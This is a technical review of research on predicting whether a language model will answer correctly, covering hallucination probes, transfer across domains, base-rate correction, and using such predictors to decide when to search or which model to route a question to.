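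Even detectors trained on long text miss many errors. The best ones, whose training also fine-tunes parts of the model, catch about 70% of invented entities while wrongly flagging 10% of genuine ones. If each claim in the ten-claim biography contained one entity, invented in the three false claims and genuine in the seven true ones, such a detector would flag on average 2.1 of the false claims and 0.7 of the true ones. It could also miss false claims about real entities, such as a claim that a scientist worked at a university where she never held a post.

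These detectors don't depend much on the state of the model that wrote the text. When Obeso and colleagues ran one model's detector on another model's writing, the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the first model's own writing. Srey and colleagues found something similar when they passed Qwen-3-8B's texts through a smaller Qwen model and applied probes trained on the smaller model. A detector's success on long text is therefore weak evidence that a model's hidden states reveal what that particular model knows.

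### Transfer to dialogue and summaries

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) provides a comparison in which the form of the output changes but the kind of error stays roughly the same. A separate "observer" model reads the supplied documents, the question and the finished response, and a linear probe on its hidden states estimates whether any part of the response is unsupported by the documents.

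The training data come from a dataset called RAGTruth and include summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data. The researchers then applied the probes, without retraining them, to HaluEval, which also contains dialogue. The ranges cover four observer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| Form of output | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 0.858–0.870 | 0.837–0.943 |
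| Summaries | 0.770–0.838 | 0.643–0.704 |
| Dialogue | not included | 0.682–0.804 |

Rathmayr and colleagues suggest that dialogue transfers poorly because the training data contain none. That can't explain why summaries, which were in the training data, transferred even worse. Training on an output form evidently isn't enough for good transfer if the new examples come from a different source.

In another test, predictions from the observer's state just before the response had an AUROC of only about 0.52. The test wasn't designed to show whether a prompt predicts errors in long text, because six different models had responded to each set of documents, so the same prompt could have both supported and unsupported responses. Still, a predictor given only the task would reach about 0.73 on the RAGTruth test set, because the share of responses with unsupported content varies so much between the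 three tasks. The state at the chosen token therefore probably captured little about the prompt.

### Predicting the facts one at a time

If the facts needed for a long answer were known in advance, a question-only predictor could identify which claim will be wrong. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) has a suitable format, pairing a long question about five facts with a short question about each. A predictor trained on short answers could score the five short questions. The average score would estimate the share of the long answer that will be correct, and the individual scores would indicate which facts the model is most likely to get wrong.

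Researchers would need to test the scores against the long answers, since a model may state a birth year correctly when asked for it alone but get it wrong in a biography. The method also doesn't work for an open request such as "Tell me about Simone Biles", where the model chooses which facts to include.

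## Training on several domains and correcting for new base rates

A predictor can fail in a new domain because it ranks the questions badly, or because it ranks them well but gives probabilities that are too high or too low. Training on several domains may improve the ranking. Correcting for the new domain's base rate changes only the probabilities, but it takes much less work.

### Four training tasks instead of one

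In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues compared two predictors of the same 52-billion-parameter model's success. They trained one on TriviaQA alone and the other on TriviaQA, mixed arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python functions. Neither was trained on GSM8K.

| Test task | Part of the four-task training? | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
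| TriviaQA | yes | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Mixed arithmetic | yes | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | yes | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | yes | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | no | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

AUROC improves most on LAMBADA and Python functions, but these gains are not evidence of transfer, because the four-task predictor was trained on other questions from both tasks. Training on the additional tasks did not hurt performance on trivia, so one predictor can work for all four tasks.

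GSM8K is the only test of transfer in the comparison. Adding training tasks raises the AUROC on it from 0.624 to 0.752, which roughly doubles the margin over chance. The variety of the training tasks may be the reason, but a predictor trained on just trivia and arithmetic might have done equally well, since GSM8K's word problems involve arithmetic. Kadavath and colleagues did not test the effect of each added task separately.

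The four-task predictor was also better calibrated on GSM8K, but it was overconfident there, whereas the trivia-trained predictor was mostly underconfident. Raising the scores to correct for underconfidence would therefore have made the four-task predictor's calibration worse.

### How a mixture can teach a predictor to recognise domains

Adding domains also introduces differences in base rate that a predictor can exploit. In the earlier example, a model answers 80 of 100 trivia questions and 20 of 100 arithmetic questions correctly. The table shows the average cross-entropy for predictors given different information.

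| What the predictor uses | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always 0.5) | 0.69 |
| The high-or-low signal about each question | 0.56 |
| The domain | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.42 |

Recognising a question's domain reduces the penalty more than using the signal about the individual question does, and it is probably easier to learn. This knowledge is useless or misleading in a new domain. A predictor trained only on trivia and arithmetic has no base rate for law questions, so it may score them like whichever of the two they resemble.

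An early study of mixed training shows how much of the benefit can come from telling datasets apart. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT on SQuAD, then trained a separate classifier, which they call a calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answers were right. BERT is a much smaller and older language model that answers by selecting words from a supplied passage. The calibrator is a judge, because its seven inputs are the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest answer probabilities.

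One version of the calibrator was trained only on SQuAD, and the other on the same total number of questions, split equally between SQuAD and one outside dataset. Half the test questions came from SQuAD and half from an outside dataset that neither version had seen. The five outside datasets give 20 combinations of outside training and test data. The table shows the average coverage, which is the share of questions the system can answer while keeping its accuracy at 80% or 90%.

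| Source of the confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and one outside dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The outside dataset adds 2.4 percentage points of coverage at 80% accuracy. This is real transfer, since the test included a dataset the calibrator had never seen. But when Kamath and colleagues trained and tested without mixing SQuAD with outside data, the calibrator was hardly better than BERT's own probability. Its advantage therefore came mostly from ranking SQuAD questions against outside questions. BERT answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly but only 18% to 48% of those in the outside datasets, so a calibrator could do well by giving lower scores to anything unlike SQuAD. Passage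 length helps it do this because length varies greatly between the datasets. Without passage length, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%.

Training on more datasets doesn't stop a predictor from relying on the question. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, fine-tuned six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters to judge their own answers. The roughly 20,000 training examples came from 16 datasets, including science exams, commonsense questions and mathematics problems. In one experiment, they kept the original labels but replaced the models' answers with incorrect ones, so the judge could learn only which questions a model tends to get wrong. On MMLU, this judge did about as well as a small neural network given the unmodified model's hidden states over the question and the real answer, but much worse than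 the judge fine-tuned on the real answers.

One remedy is to balance the labels within each domain. Taking 20 right and 20 wrong answers from trivia, and the same from arithmetic, would make the domain useless for predicting whether an answer is right. This discards 120 of the 200 questions, but giving the rarer outcome in each domain more weight has the same effect without discarding any. Finer cues, such as a low success rate on history questions within trivia, remain unless the researcher also balances the labels within each topic.

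### Leaving one domain out

Leave-one-domain-out testing measures whether mixed training helps with unfamiliar questions. Given five domains, a researcher trains a predictor on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each domain has served as the test once. The researcher must also choose the layer and any threshold using only the four training domains. Kadavath and colleagues ran one of the five possible rounds for their tasks, holding out GSM8K.

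The AUROC on each omitted domain should be compared with that of three other predictors. One trained on a single domain with the same number of labels shows whether variety helps. One trained on the omitted domain shows how much better the predictor trained on the mixture could have done. A text-only baseline trained on the same mixture shows whether the hidden states add anything.

The result also depends on how closely the remaining domains resemble the omitted one. In the experiments by Kamath and colleagues, training on either TriviaQA or SearchQA helped with the other, probably because both use passages from web search results. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. An average over all rounds would hide this failure. If two datasets are nearly the same, the researcher should leave out both at once.

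Kapoor and colleagues trained their judges on 16 datasets that contained almost no social science questions, but the judges did about as well on the social science part of MMLU as on the other parts. They didn't train a version on a single dataset for comparison, so the result doesn't show that the variety of training datasets explains the transfer.

The training data also contained no programming. The next table shows results on 62 easy coding problems. The comparison method asks the original model whether its answer is true. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between predicted probabilities and observed success rates.

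| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, asking the model | AUROC, trained judge | Calibration error, asking the model | Calibration error, trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 41 | 46 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 70 | 21 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 53 | 56 |

Training improved the ranking for all three models, though the Llama result depends on only two solved problems. Calibration improved greatly for one model and became slightly worse for the other two. Llama solved 3% of the problems, so a calibration error of 46 points means the judge's average forecast was between 43% and 50%.

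Xiao and colleagues' Generalized Correctness Models had a similar calibration problem. One network, trained on eight models' marked MMLU answers, judged Llama 3.1 8B's TriviaQA answers with an AUROC of 0.896, while a network trained on Llama's own marked TriviaQA answers reached 0.895. But the MMLU-trained network had a calibration error of 10.5 points, compared with 2.3 for the TriviaQA-trained one. Recalibrating the MMLU-trained network on 5% of the marked TriviaQA answers, or about 700, reduced its error to 3.1 points.

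The network also transferred to models whose records were not in its training data. Its AUROC was 0.876 for Phi-3-mini, compared with 0.853 for a network trained on that model's own record. For Qwen 3 32B, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.877 and 0.876.

These transfer tests used the version that reads the answer, so the networks could use their own knowledge to spot wrong answers, which a question-only predictor can't do. Records from several models improved the question-only version on familiar MMLU questions, but that isn't evidence of transfer to new subjects.

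*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) changes the training target instead of adding domains. It trains linear probes to predict semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. These probes detected hallucinations on unseen tasks better than probes trained on correctness. Semantic entropy can be computed without correctness labels, so a developer could also train such a probe on questions from the new domain. The probe would still miss cases where the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

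### Correcting probabilities for a new base rate

When a predictor's ranking transfers to a new domain but its probabilities don't, a change in base rate may be the cause. Suppose a predictor is trained on a domain where the model answers 60% of questions correctly, and its scores are calibrated there. In the new domain, the model answers only 20% correctly. Suppose also that in both domains, 14% of the questions the model gets right and 9% of those it gets wrong receive a score of 0.70. The model then answers 70% of the questions with that score correctly in the first domain, but only 28% in the new one.

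| Questions | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old domain, all | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Old domain, score of 0.70 | 84 | 36 | 70% |
| New domain, all | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| New domain, score of 0.70 | 28 | 72 | 28% |

A score of 0.70 should therefore become 0.28 in the new domain. The general rule follows from Bayes' rule. If π is the old base rate and p is the probability of success for questions with a given score, then

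p/(1 − p) = L · π/(1 − π).

Here L is how many times more common the score is among right answers than among wrong ones, which is 14/9 in the example. If L stays the same while the base rate changes to π′, the new probability p′ satisfies the same equation with π′ in place of π. Dividing one equation by the other removes L. Taking logarithms then gives

logit(p′) = logit(p) + logit(π′) − logit(π), where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)).

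In the example, logit(p′) = 0.847 − 1.386 − 0.405 = −0.944, so p′ is about 0.28. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even a predictor perfectly calibrated on its original data needs this correction.

The correction subtracts 1.79 from the log-odds of every question in the new domain, so the order of the questions and the AUROC within the domain stay the same.

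Pooled AUROC can change because each domain gets its own correction. In the trivia and arithmetic example, the high-or-low signal gives scores of 0.75 and 0.25 in both domains. Correcting from the overall base rate of 50% to each domain's own rate changes these to 0.92 and 0.57 for trivia, and 0.43 and 0.08 for arithmetic. The corrected scores give the same ranking as the earlier predictor that combined the signal with the base rates, so pooled AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.88.

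### When the correction goes wrong

The correction assumes that only the proportions of right and wrong answers change. The distribution of scores must stay the same across domains for questions the model gets right, and also for questions it gets wrong. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) call this label shift in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. Their motivating example is medical diagnosis, where a disease may become more common while its symptoms stay the same.

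Results for BERT allow a rough check of the assumption. When BERT gave its answer a probability of 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% on outside datasets. BERT's overall accuracy was 81% on SQuAD and averaged 39% on the others. Correcting for this difference lowers the 80% to 37%, which is somewhat below the observed 45% but much closer to it than 80% is.

The assumption seems to fail badly for the trivia-trained predictor on LAMBADA. In the earlier illustration, every passage scored 0.2 although the model knew about 65% of them. If the base rate on trivia was 50%, the correction would raise the scores only to 0.32, about half what they should be.

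With obscure facts, the correction can count the same change twice. Suppose a predictor responds to fame and has already lowered its scores to 0.2 for a set of obscure questions. If the model answers 20% of them correctly, these scores are already calibrated, and correcting them from a base rate of 60% to one of 20% would reduce them to 0.04.

The average score can help detect both problems. Suppose questions the model got right in the old domain had an average score of 0.70, and those it got wrong had an average of 0.45. If the assumption holds and the new base rate is 20%, the average uncorrected score in the new domain should be 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.50. An average of 0.2 would mean that something other than the base rate had changed the scores. It would then be safer to fit the relation between score and success on graded answers from the new domain, as Xiao and colleagues did with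 TriviaQA.

### Finding the new base rate

The simplest way to estimate the new base rate is to grade a random sample of the model's answers, which takes far fewer labels than training a new predictor. If 20 of 100 answers are right, the estimate is 20%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. A score of 0.70 would then be corrected to 0.23 if the base rate is 16%, one standard error below the estimate, and to 0.33 if it is 24%, one standard error above.

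Lipton and colleagues estimate the base rate without any labels from the new domain. Suppose that a threshold marks as known 75% of the questions the model gets right in the old domain and 25% of those it gets wrong. If the same threshold marks 35% of questions in the new domain, the new base rate π′ satisfies

0.35 = 0.75π′ + 0.25(1 − π′),

so π′ is 20%. The method works even if the scores are not calibrated, but the threshold must mark right and wrong answers at different rates, and the estimate is more precise when those rates are far apart. It also relies on the same assumption as the correction. If the predictor gave low scores to almost everything and marked only 5% of the new questions as known, the estimated base rate would be −40%. That impossible value would at least reveal the problem, whereas a smaller violation could produce an estimate that looks plausible but is wrong.

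Another method finds the base rate that best fits the new scores and uses it to correct them, again without labels or retraining. It requires calibrated probabilities, which neural networks often don't provide. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) found in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that the method works very well if the scores are calibrated first. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) shows that the best adjustment under label shift combines ordinary recalibration with a correction for the shift. For a "do I know this" predictor, the recalibration can use marked answers from the old domain.

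Training on several domains makes it harder to choose the old base rate for the correction. In the example, training data with equal amounts of trivia and arithmetic has an overall base rate of 50%, but the predictor's scores may reflect separate base rates of 80% for trivia and 20% for arithmetic. If the predictor gives 0.70 to a question from a new domain with a base rate of 20%, the corrected score is 0.37 using an old base rate of 50%, 0.13 using 80%, and 0.70 using 20%. Balancing right and wrong answers within each training domain would largely remove this ambiguity, because the old base rate would then be 50% in every domain.

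## Using predictors to decide when to look things up and which model to ask

A predictor of success is most useful when a system has a choice to make before the model answers. The system can let the model answer from memory or first search for relevant text, which takes time and money. It can also choose between a cheap model and an expensive one. Each choice involves weighing the predicted chance of success against the time or money required.

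### The two decision rules

Suppose a model has a chance p of answering correctly from memory and a chance r of answering correctly after a search that costs c. The system should search if

r − p > λc,

where λ sets how much accuracy a unit of cost is worth. If λc is 0.05, a search has to raise the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points.

A question with p = 0.3 and r = 0.7 is then worth a search. A question with p = 0.9 and r = 0.8 isn't, because searching is more likely to make a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. Searching also isn't worthwhile when p = 0.1 and r = 0.12, since the model probably can't answer the question and the search probably won't find the answer. A "do I know this" predictor estimates only p, which is enough if r is about the same for every question. If r is 0.7, for example, a search is worthwhile whenever p is below 0.65.

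For routing, the system chooses the model i with the highest value of

pᵢ − λcᵢ,

where pᵢ is that model's predicted chance of success and cᵢ is its cost. The table applies this rule to one question and two models.

| Model | Predicted success | Cost | Value at λ = 0.1 | Value at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Large | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The large model is the better choice at λ = 0.1 and the small one at λ = 0.2. The choice changes at λ = 0.15/0.9, or about 0.17, where the large model's extra accuracy exactly offsets its extra cost.

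If the predictor wrongly gives the small model a 0.50 chance of success, the small model's value at λ = 0.2 falls to 0.48, so the system picks the large model at ten times the cost. The same error on every question would leave the AUROC unchanged, but any such error larger than 0.03 changes the choice here. An equal error in both models' predictions would cancel out, so the rule depends on how accurately the predictors estimate the difference between the models' chances of success. A system would need to recalibrate the trivia-trained predictor's arithmetic scores before using them in this rule.

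### Searching only for obscure subjects

*When Not to Trust Language Models*, the 2022 paper that introduced PopQA, used a retrieval rule based on popularity rather than any signal from the model. The rule retrieves a passage only when the Wikipedia page views of a question's subject fall below a threshold. On PopQA, this improved performance by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3, presumably because prompts without a passage are shorter.

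The rule works because searching helps most on questions that models are least able to answer from memory. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-3 answered 19% correctly from memory, and a much smaller model with 2.7 billion parameters did better when given retrieved passages. On popular subjects, retrieved passages sometimes made large models' answers worse.

For some kinds of question, a subject's popularity is a poor guide to whether a search is needed. Models often answered questions about even an obscure subject's country correctly, apparently by using clues in the name. Still, the result shows that a system can save money on searches using only information about the question.

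### Comparing ways to decide when to search

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison. It tested 35 methods with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets, using word matching to find Wikipedia passages. Eight methods were systems designed to decide when to search. The other 27 were general uncertainty scores, such as the entropy of the model's token probabilities, and a classifier trained on each score decided whether to search.

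The uncertainty scores require the model to draft an answer first, so they are not question-only predictors. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (Marina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) used the same datasets and model to test features of the question instead, including its type and the popularity of its subject.

The table shows the share of responses that contained the correct answer, with the average number of searches per question in brackets. "Best uncertainty score" is the best of the 27 scores for each dataset. The last column, which Marina and colleagues report, is for an ideal system with advance knowledge of whether the model will succeed without a search. The last three datasets require combining several facts.

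| Dataset | Never search | Always search | Best uncertainty score | Perfect prediction of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 51.2% (0.81) | 60.8% (0.55) |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.8% (0.96) | 36.0% (0.82) |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 66.2% (0.28) | 73.6% (0.36) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 38.4% (0.98) | 50.0% (0.68) |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% (0.99) | 46.0% (0.71) |
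| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.4% (0.99) | 16.4% (0.89) |

TriviaQA is the only dataset where an uncertainty score both improves accuracy and avoids most of the searches. On four of the other datasets, the best system runs a search on at least 96% of questions, which is almost the same as always searching.

The improvement on TriviaQA is also small. Using the best score to decide when to search gets 13 more of the 500 questions right than never searching, and choosing the best of 27 methods on the test questions exaggerates that gain. The five scores that Moskvoretskii and colleagues examine most closely reach between 64.0% and 65.0%.

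We can also use the last column to calculate how often searching helps and how often it hurts. The ideal system searches only when the model would otherwise fail, so it beats never searching by the share of questions that a search corrects, and it beats always searching by the share that a search spoils. On TriviaQA, a search corrects 10.0% of the answers and spoils 12.6%. On Natural Questions, it corrects 16.2% and spoils 11.2%.

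Even a system that knows p perfectly therefore makes many useless searches. On Natural Questions, this ideal system searches on 55% of questions but corrects its answer on only 16% of all questions, so about seven in ten searches don't help. On MuSiQue, more than nine in ten don't help. A system that also predicted r could reach the same accuracy with far fewer searches.

Predicting r is a different problem because r depends on what the search will find. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes retrieval as worthwhile when it removes more uncertainty than it adds, and notes that standard uncertainty scores may not rise when the retrieved text conflicts with the answer.

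### What the searches cost

Drafting an answer before deciding whether to search reduces searches but uses more model calls. On TriviaQA, the best uncertainty score needs 0.28 searches and 1.3 model calls per question, while always searching needs one of each. Scores that compare several sampled answers may need more calls than reported, because the reported number seems to leave out the additional samples. A question-only predictor would avoid drafting and sampling, since the model only has to read the question before the system decides.

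The purpose-built systems can use far more compute. DRAGIN, which can search repeatedly while the model is writing, answers 66.6% of TriviaQA questions correctly but needs 4.1 model calls and 2.06 searches per question. Another system, Rowen, checks whether answers agree across languages or models. Its lower-compute versions make nearly 29 model calls per question and reach 65.6% accuracy.

High accuracy doesn't show that a system can predict when the model needs help. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, DRAGIN reaches 45.6% accuracy, compared with 37.4% from always searching once, but its AUROC for predicting whether the model would succeed without a search is 0.46. Its higher accuracy probably comes from searching several times for questions that require several facts.

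The SeaKR system, which uses the consistency of the model's internal states, predicts success well on single-fact questions, with AUROCs of 0.78 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on SQuAD. It is only slightly better than chance on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and worse than chance on 2WikiMultiHopQA, with an AUROC of 0.37. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that internal states may contain little information about whether a model can answer more complex questions. The drop in performance resembles the poor transfer from trivia to word problems, although SeaKR, unlike a question-only probe, needs many model calls.

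### Deciding from the question alone

Marina and colleagues found that features of the question performed about as well as uncertainty scores, with no extra model calls. On TriviaQA, a classifier using only question type got 64.0% right with 0.29 searches per question, and one using only popularity got 63.2% right with 0.15. On Natural Questions, the popularity classifier got 49.8% right, but it searched for 92% of the questions.

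These results don't show that question features are a good substitute for information about the model. On TriviaQA, the system answered two more questions correctly out of 500 with the question-type classifier than it did when it never searched, and two fewer with the popularity classifier. On most of the other datasets, the system searched nearly every time whether it used question features or uncertainty scores, so the two approaches were bound to have similar accuracy.

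MuSiQue is a partial exception. Combining all the question features may have improved accuracy there, reaching 12.2% compared with 10.6% for never searching and 10.0% for always searching. But the combination didn't save any searches. One of its inputs is the relevance of the retrieved passage, so it had to search for every question before deciding whether to use the result.

Chen and colleagues tested Internal Confidence, a score that comes from the answering model and needs no draft answer. They used it to decide when a 3.8-billion-parameter model should read web search results for TriviaQA questions and, in a separate test, when it should pass a question to an 8-billion-parameter model. In both tests, they found thresholds that reduced use of the search results or the larger model without reducing accuracy. These thresholds came from TriviaQA results and may not suit other datasets, especially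 since the score's calibration varies so much between datasets.

### Transfer between datasets

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also trained each uncertainty-based system on one dataset and tested it on the others. Final accuracy usually fell by less than 4% of its original value, and they describe the methods as robust in this respect. But the systems became worse at identifying which questions the model could answer from memory and tended to search more often.

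The small loss in accuracy is weak evidence that the predictors transferred. On every dataset except TriviaQA, a system that ignored its predictor and always searched would also lose less than 4% compared with the best uncertainty score. A predictor that failed completely could therefore seem to transfer well if it failed by triggering too many searches. The number of searches and the AUROC for predicting whether the model answers correctly from memory are more informative, because neither depends on whether searching corrects the predictor's mistakes.

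### Routing mathematics problems with probes

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to route mathematics problems among five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the three reasoning settings of GPT-OSS-20B. Each option had its own probe, trained to predict whether the option's majority-vote answer would be correct. The router applied the rule above, with each option's average cost scaled to between 0 and 1.

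The table shows results on the 5,000 MATH test problems, with costs based on a commercial provider's prices. The λ = 0.1 row also includes the cost of reading each problem with every model to run the probes.

| System | Correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.4% | $18.43 |
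| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Router, λ = 0.4 | 90.9% | $8.29 |
| Router, λ = 0.2 | 91.7% | $10.35 |
| Router, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Router, λ = 0 | 93.0% | $28.37 |
| Perfect prediction for every model | 95.7% | $6.37 |

At λ = 0.1, the router matches the accuracy of the high setting and costs 69% less (Lugoloobi and colleagues round this to 70%). But using the medium setting alone costs 71% less than the high setting, and its accuracy is only 0.6 percentage points lower. Most of the saving therefore comes from avoiding the high setting, which is poor value, and a developer could do that without a probe.

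The router improved modestly on the medium setting. At λ = 0.2, it was 0.3 points more accurate and 12% cheaper. A cascade that used Qwen2.5-Math-7B when that model's predicted success was at least 0.6, and the medium setting otherwise, matched the medium setting's accuracy at 17% lower cost.

Sending a random 55% of the problems to the medium setting and the rest to the low setting would cost about $8.29 and get 89.2% right. The router gets 90.9% right for the same price. Its probes therefore help it decide which problems need the more expensive setting, and the 1.7-point improvement doesn't depend on one model being better value overall.

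With cost ignored (λ = 0), the router gets 93.0% right, one point more than the best single option. The probes must therefore provide some information about which model will do better on a particular problem. That information could still come from the problem's wording, for example if the mathematics model is relatively strong in algebra and a probe detects the topic.

### AIME and GSM8K

The high setting solves 28 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, and the medium setting solves 25. The router also solves 28. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that it costs 37% less, but the dollar amounts they give, $1.15 and $1.75, correspond to a 34% reduction.

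There are too few problems to show that the probes chose well. The router sent 16 problems to the high setting and nearly all the rest to the medium one. If the high setting can solve three problems that the medium one can't, and the two otherwise perform the same, a random choice of 16 problems would include all three about 14% of the time. The researchers also tried several values of λ, including this one, on the same problems.

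On GSM8K, a single cheap model is good enough. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves 94.5% of the problems for $0.43, while GPT-OSS on its high setting solves 94.4% for $2.14. The router also solves 94.5%, for $0.47, which is 78% less than the most expensive option and slightly more than using the cheap model for everything.

It is unclear whether the probes for AIME and GSM8K were trained on MATH or on problems from each benchmark's own family, so we can't count the results as evidence that a router works on unfamiliar questions.

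### Questions on which the models differ

The routing rule needs more information than which questions are hard. Suppose a small and a large model answer the same 100 questions, with the following results.

| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 60 | 5 |
| Small model wrong | 20 | 15 |

With costs of 0.1 and 1.0 per question, as before, routers with different information would do as follows.

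| Router | Questions sent to the large model | Right answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the large model | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Perfect prediction for the small model | 35 | 85 | 41.5 |
| Perfect prediction for both models | 20 | 85 | 28 |

A router that uses a perfect predictor for the small model wastes money on the 15 questions that neither model can answer, just as the ideal search system wastes searches on questions that a search can't help answer. Routing affects accuracy only on the 25 questions where the models differ. A router could have a high AUROC for each model by ranking easy questions above hopeless ones, without helping on these 25.

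Testing a router on questions where its models disagree would show whether it can do more than recognise difficulty. In tests of this kind on MATH, probes that saw only the question did no better reading the answering model's own hidden states than reading another model's. If that holds, a router for mathematics might work about as well with probes on a single model, trained on each candidate's successes and failures. It would also avoid running every candidate on every question.

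The other important comparison would be with a text-only router trained on the same labels. Lugoloobi and colleagues compare their router with a version of *IRT-Router* (2025), which estimates each question's difficulty from a text embedding. On MATH, that router sent 94% of the problems to the high setting and got 92.0% right for $38.60. This is weak evidence of how much text alone could save, because a router that nearly always picks the most expensive option may give too little weight to cost. Their word-frequency predictor would have been a fairer comparison, but they didn't use it for routing.

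The perfect router in these experiments is also an unrealistic target. Suppose two models each have a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of each other. A router that chooses after both answers are graded would be right 99% of the time, but no predictor could do better than 90%, because neither model is the better choice for any question. Part of the gap between a real router and a perfect one may come from this kind of luck.

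### Routers on unseen domains

Routers often do badly on tasks that were missing from their training data. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) tested three routers on programming, commonsense completion and HotpotQA after training them on other tasks. Always using the largest model averaged 64.5%, while two existing routers, RouterDC and GraphRouter, averaged 44.6% and 52.5%. On HotpotQA they scored 25.0% and 22.2%, below the 27.5% from always using the smallest model. The paper's own router averaged 66.1%, but this is only slightly above the largest model's score and covers only three tasks. *SeLMRoute* (2026) also found lower accuracy on unseen datasets for every question representation it tested.

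The loss is smaller when only the subject changes. *LLM Router* (2026) trained routers on science, technology and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and tested them on its humanities and social science questions. It compared them with the same type of router trained on the full mixture of questions.

| Router | Trained on science and mathematics | Trained on the full mixture |
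|---|---|---|
| Neural network on hidden states | 88.2% | 88.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.4% | 85.8% |
| Matrix factorisation | 81.9% | 86.0% |
| GraphRouter | 85.6% | 91.3% |

GraphRouter is the best of these when trained on the full mixture, but loses 5.7 points when it isn't. The hidden-state router loses only 0.7, but the nearest-neighbour router loses even less, so a small loss alone doesn't show that the hidden states contain a signal that transfers. Both sets of questions also come from the same exam, and according to the paper, its router is not guaranteed to work on radically different questions.

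Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*. They used two collections of recorded model answers, RouterBench (34,771 prompts from seven datasets, answered by 11 models) and SPROUT (43,887 prompts from six datasets, answered by 13 models). They left out one dataset at a time, trained on the rest, and tested on the omitted one.

They represented each question in two ways, as a text embedding and as the hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B at the last token, three quarters of the way through the network. They used each representation with the same routing methods. The simplest method finds the 100 training questions most similar to a new one and averages each model's success and cost on them. Family Adaptation instead estimates how much a question resembles each training dataset and uses those estimates to combine the models' average results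 on the datasets.

The table gives the average utility, which is success minus λ times cost, over 13 values of λ.

| Method | RouterBench, text | RouterBench, hidden state | SPROUT, text | SPROUT, hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.6615 | 0.7007 | 0.7529 | 0.7731 |
| Linear regression | 0.6796 | 0.6902 | 0.7674 | 0.7712 |
| Small neural network | 0.6755 | 0.6918 | 0.7564 | 0.7667 |
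| Family Adaptation | 0.7006 | 0.7157 | 0.7603 | 0.7767 |

Always choosing the best single model for each value of λ gives 0.6618 on RouterBench and 0.7575 on SPROUT. The text-based nearest-neighbour router is no better on either collection. When a dataset is missing from the training data, the nearest questions mostly come from one other dataset with a similar topic or format, and that dataset is rarely the best guide to which model to choose.

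Hidden states improve all four methods, perhaps only because Qwen represents the question in a way that is more useful for routing. The improvement isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because the router predicts every candidate's success from the same Qwen hidden states rather than from each candidate's own.

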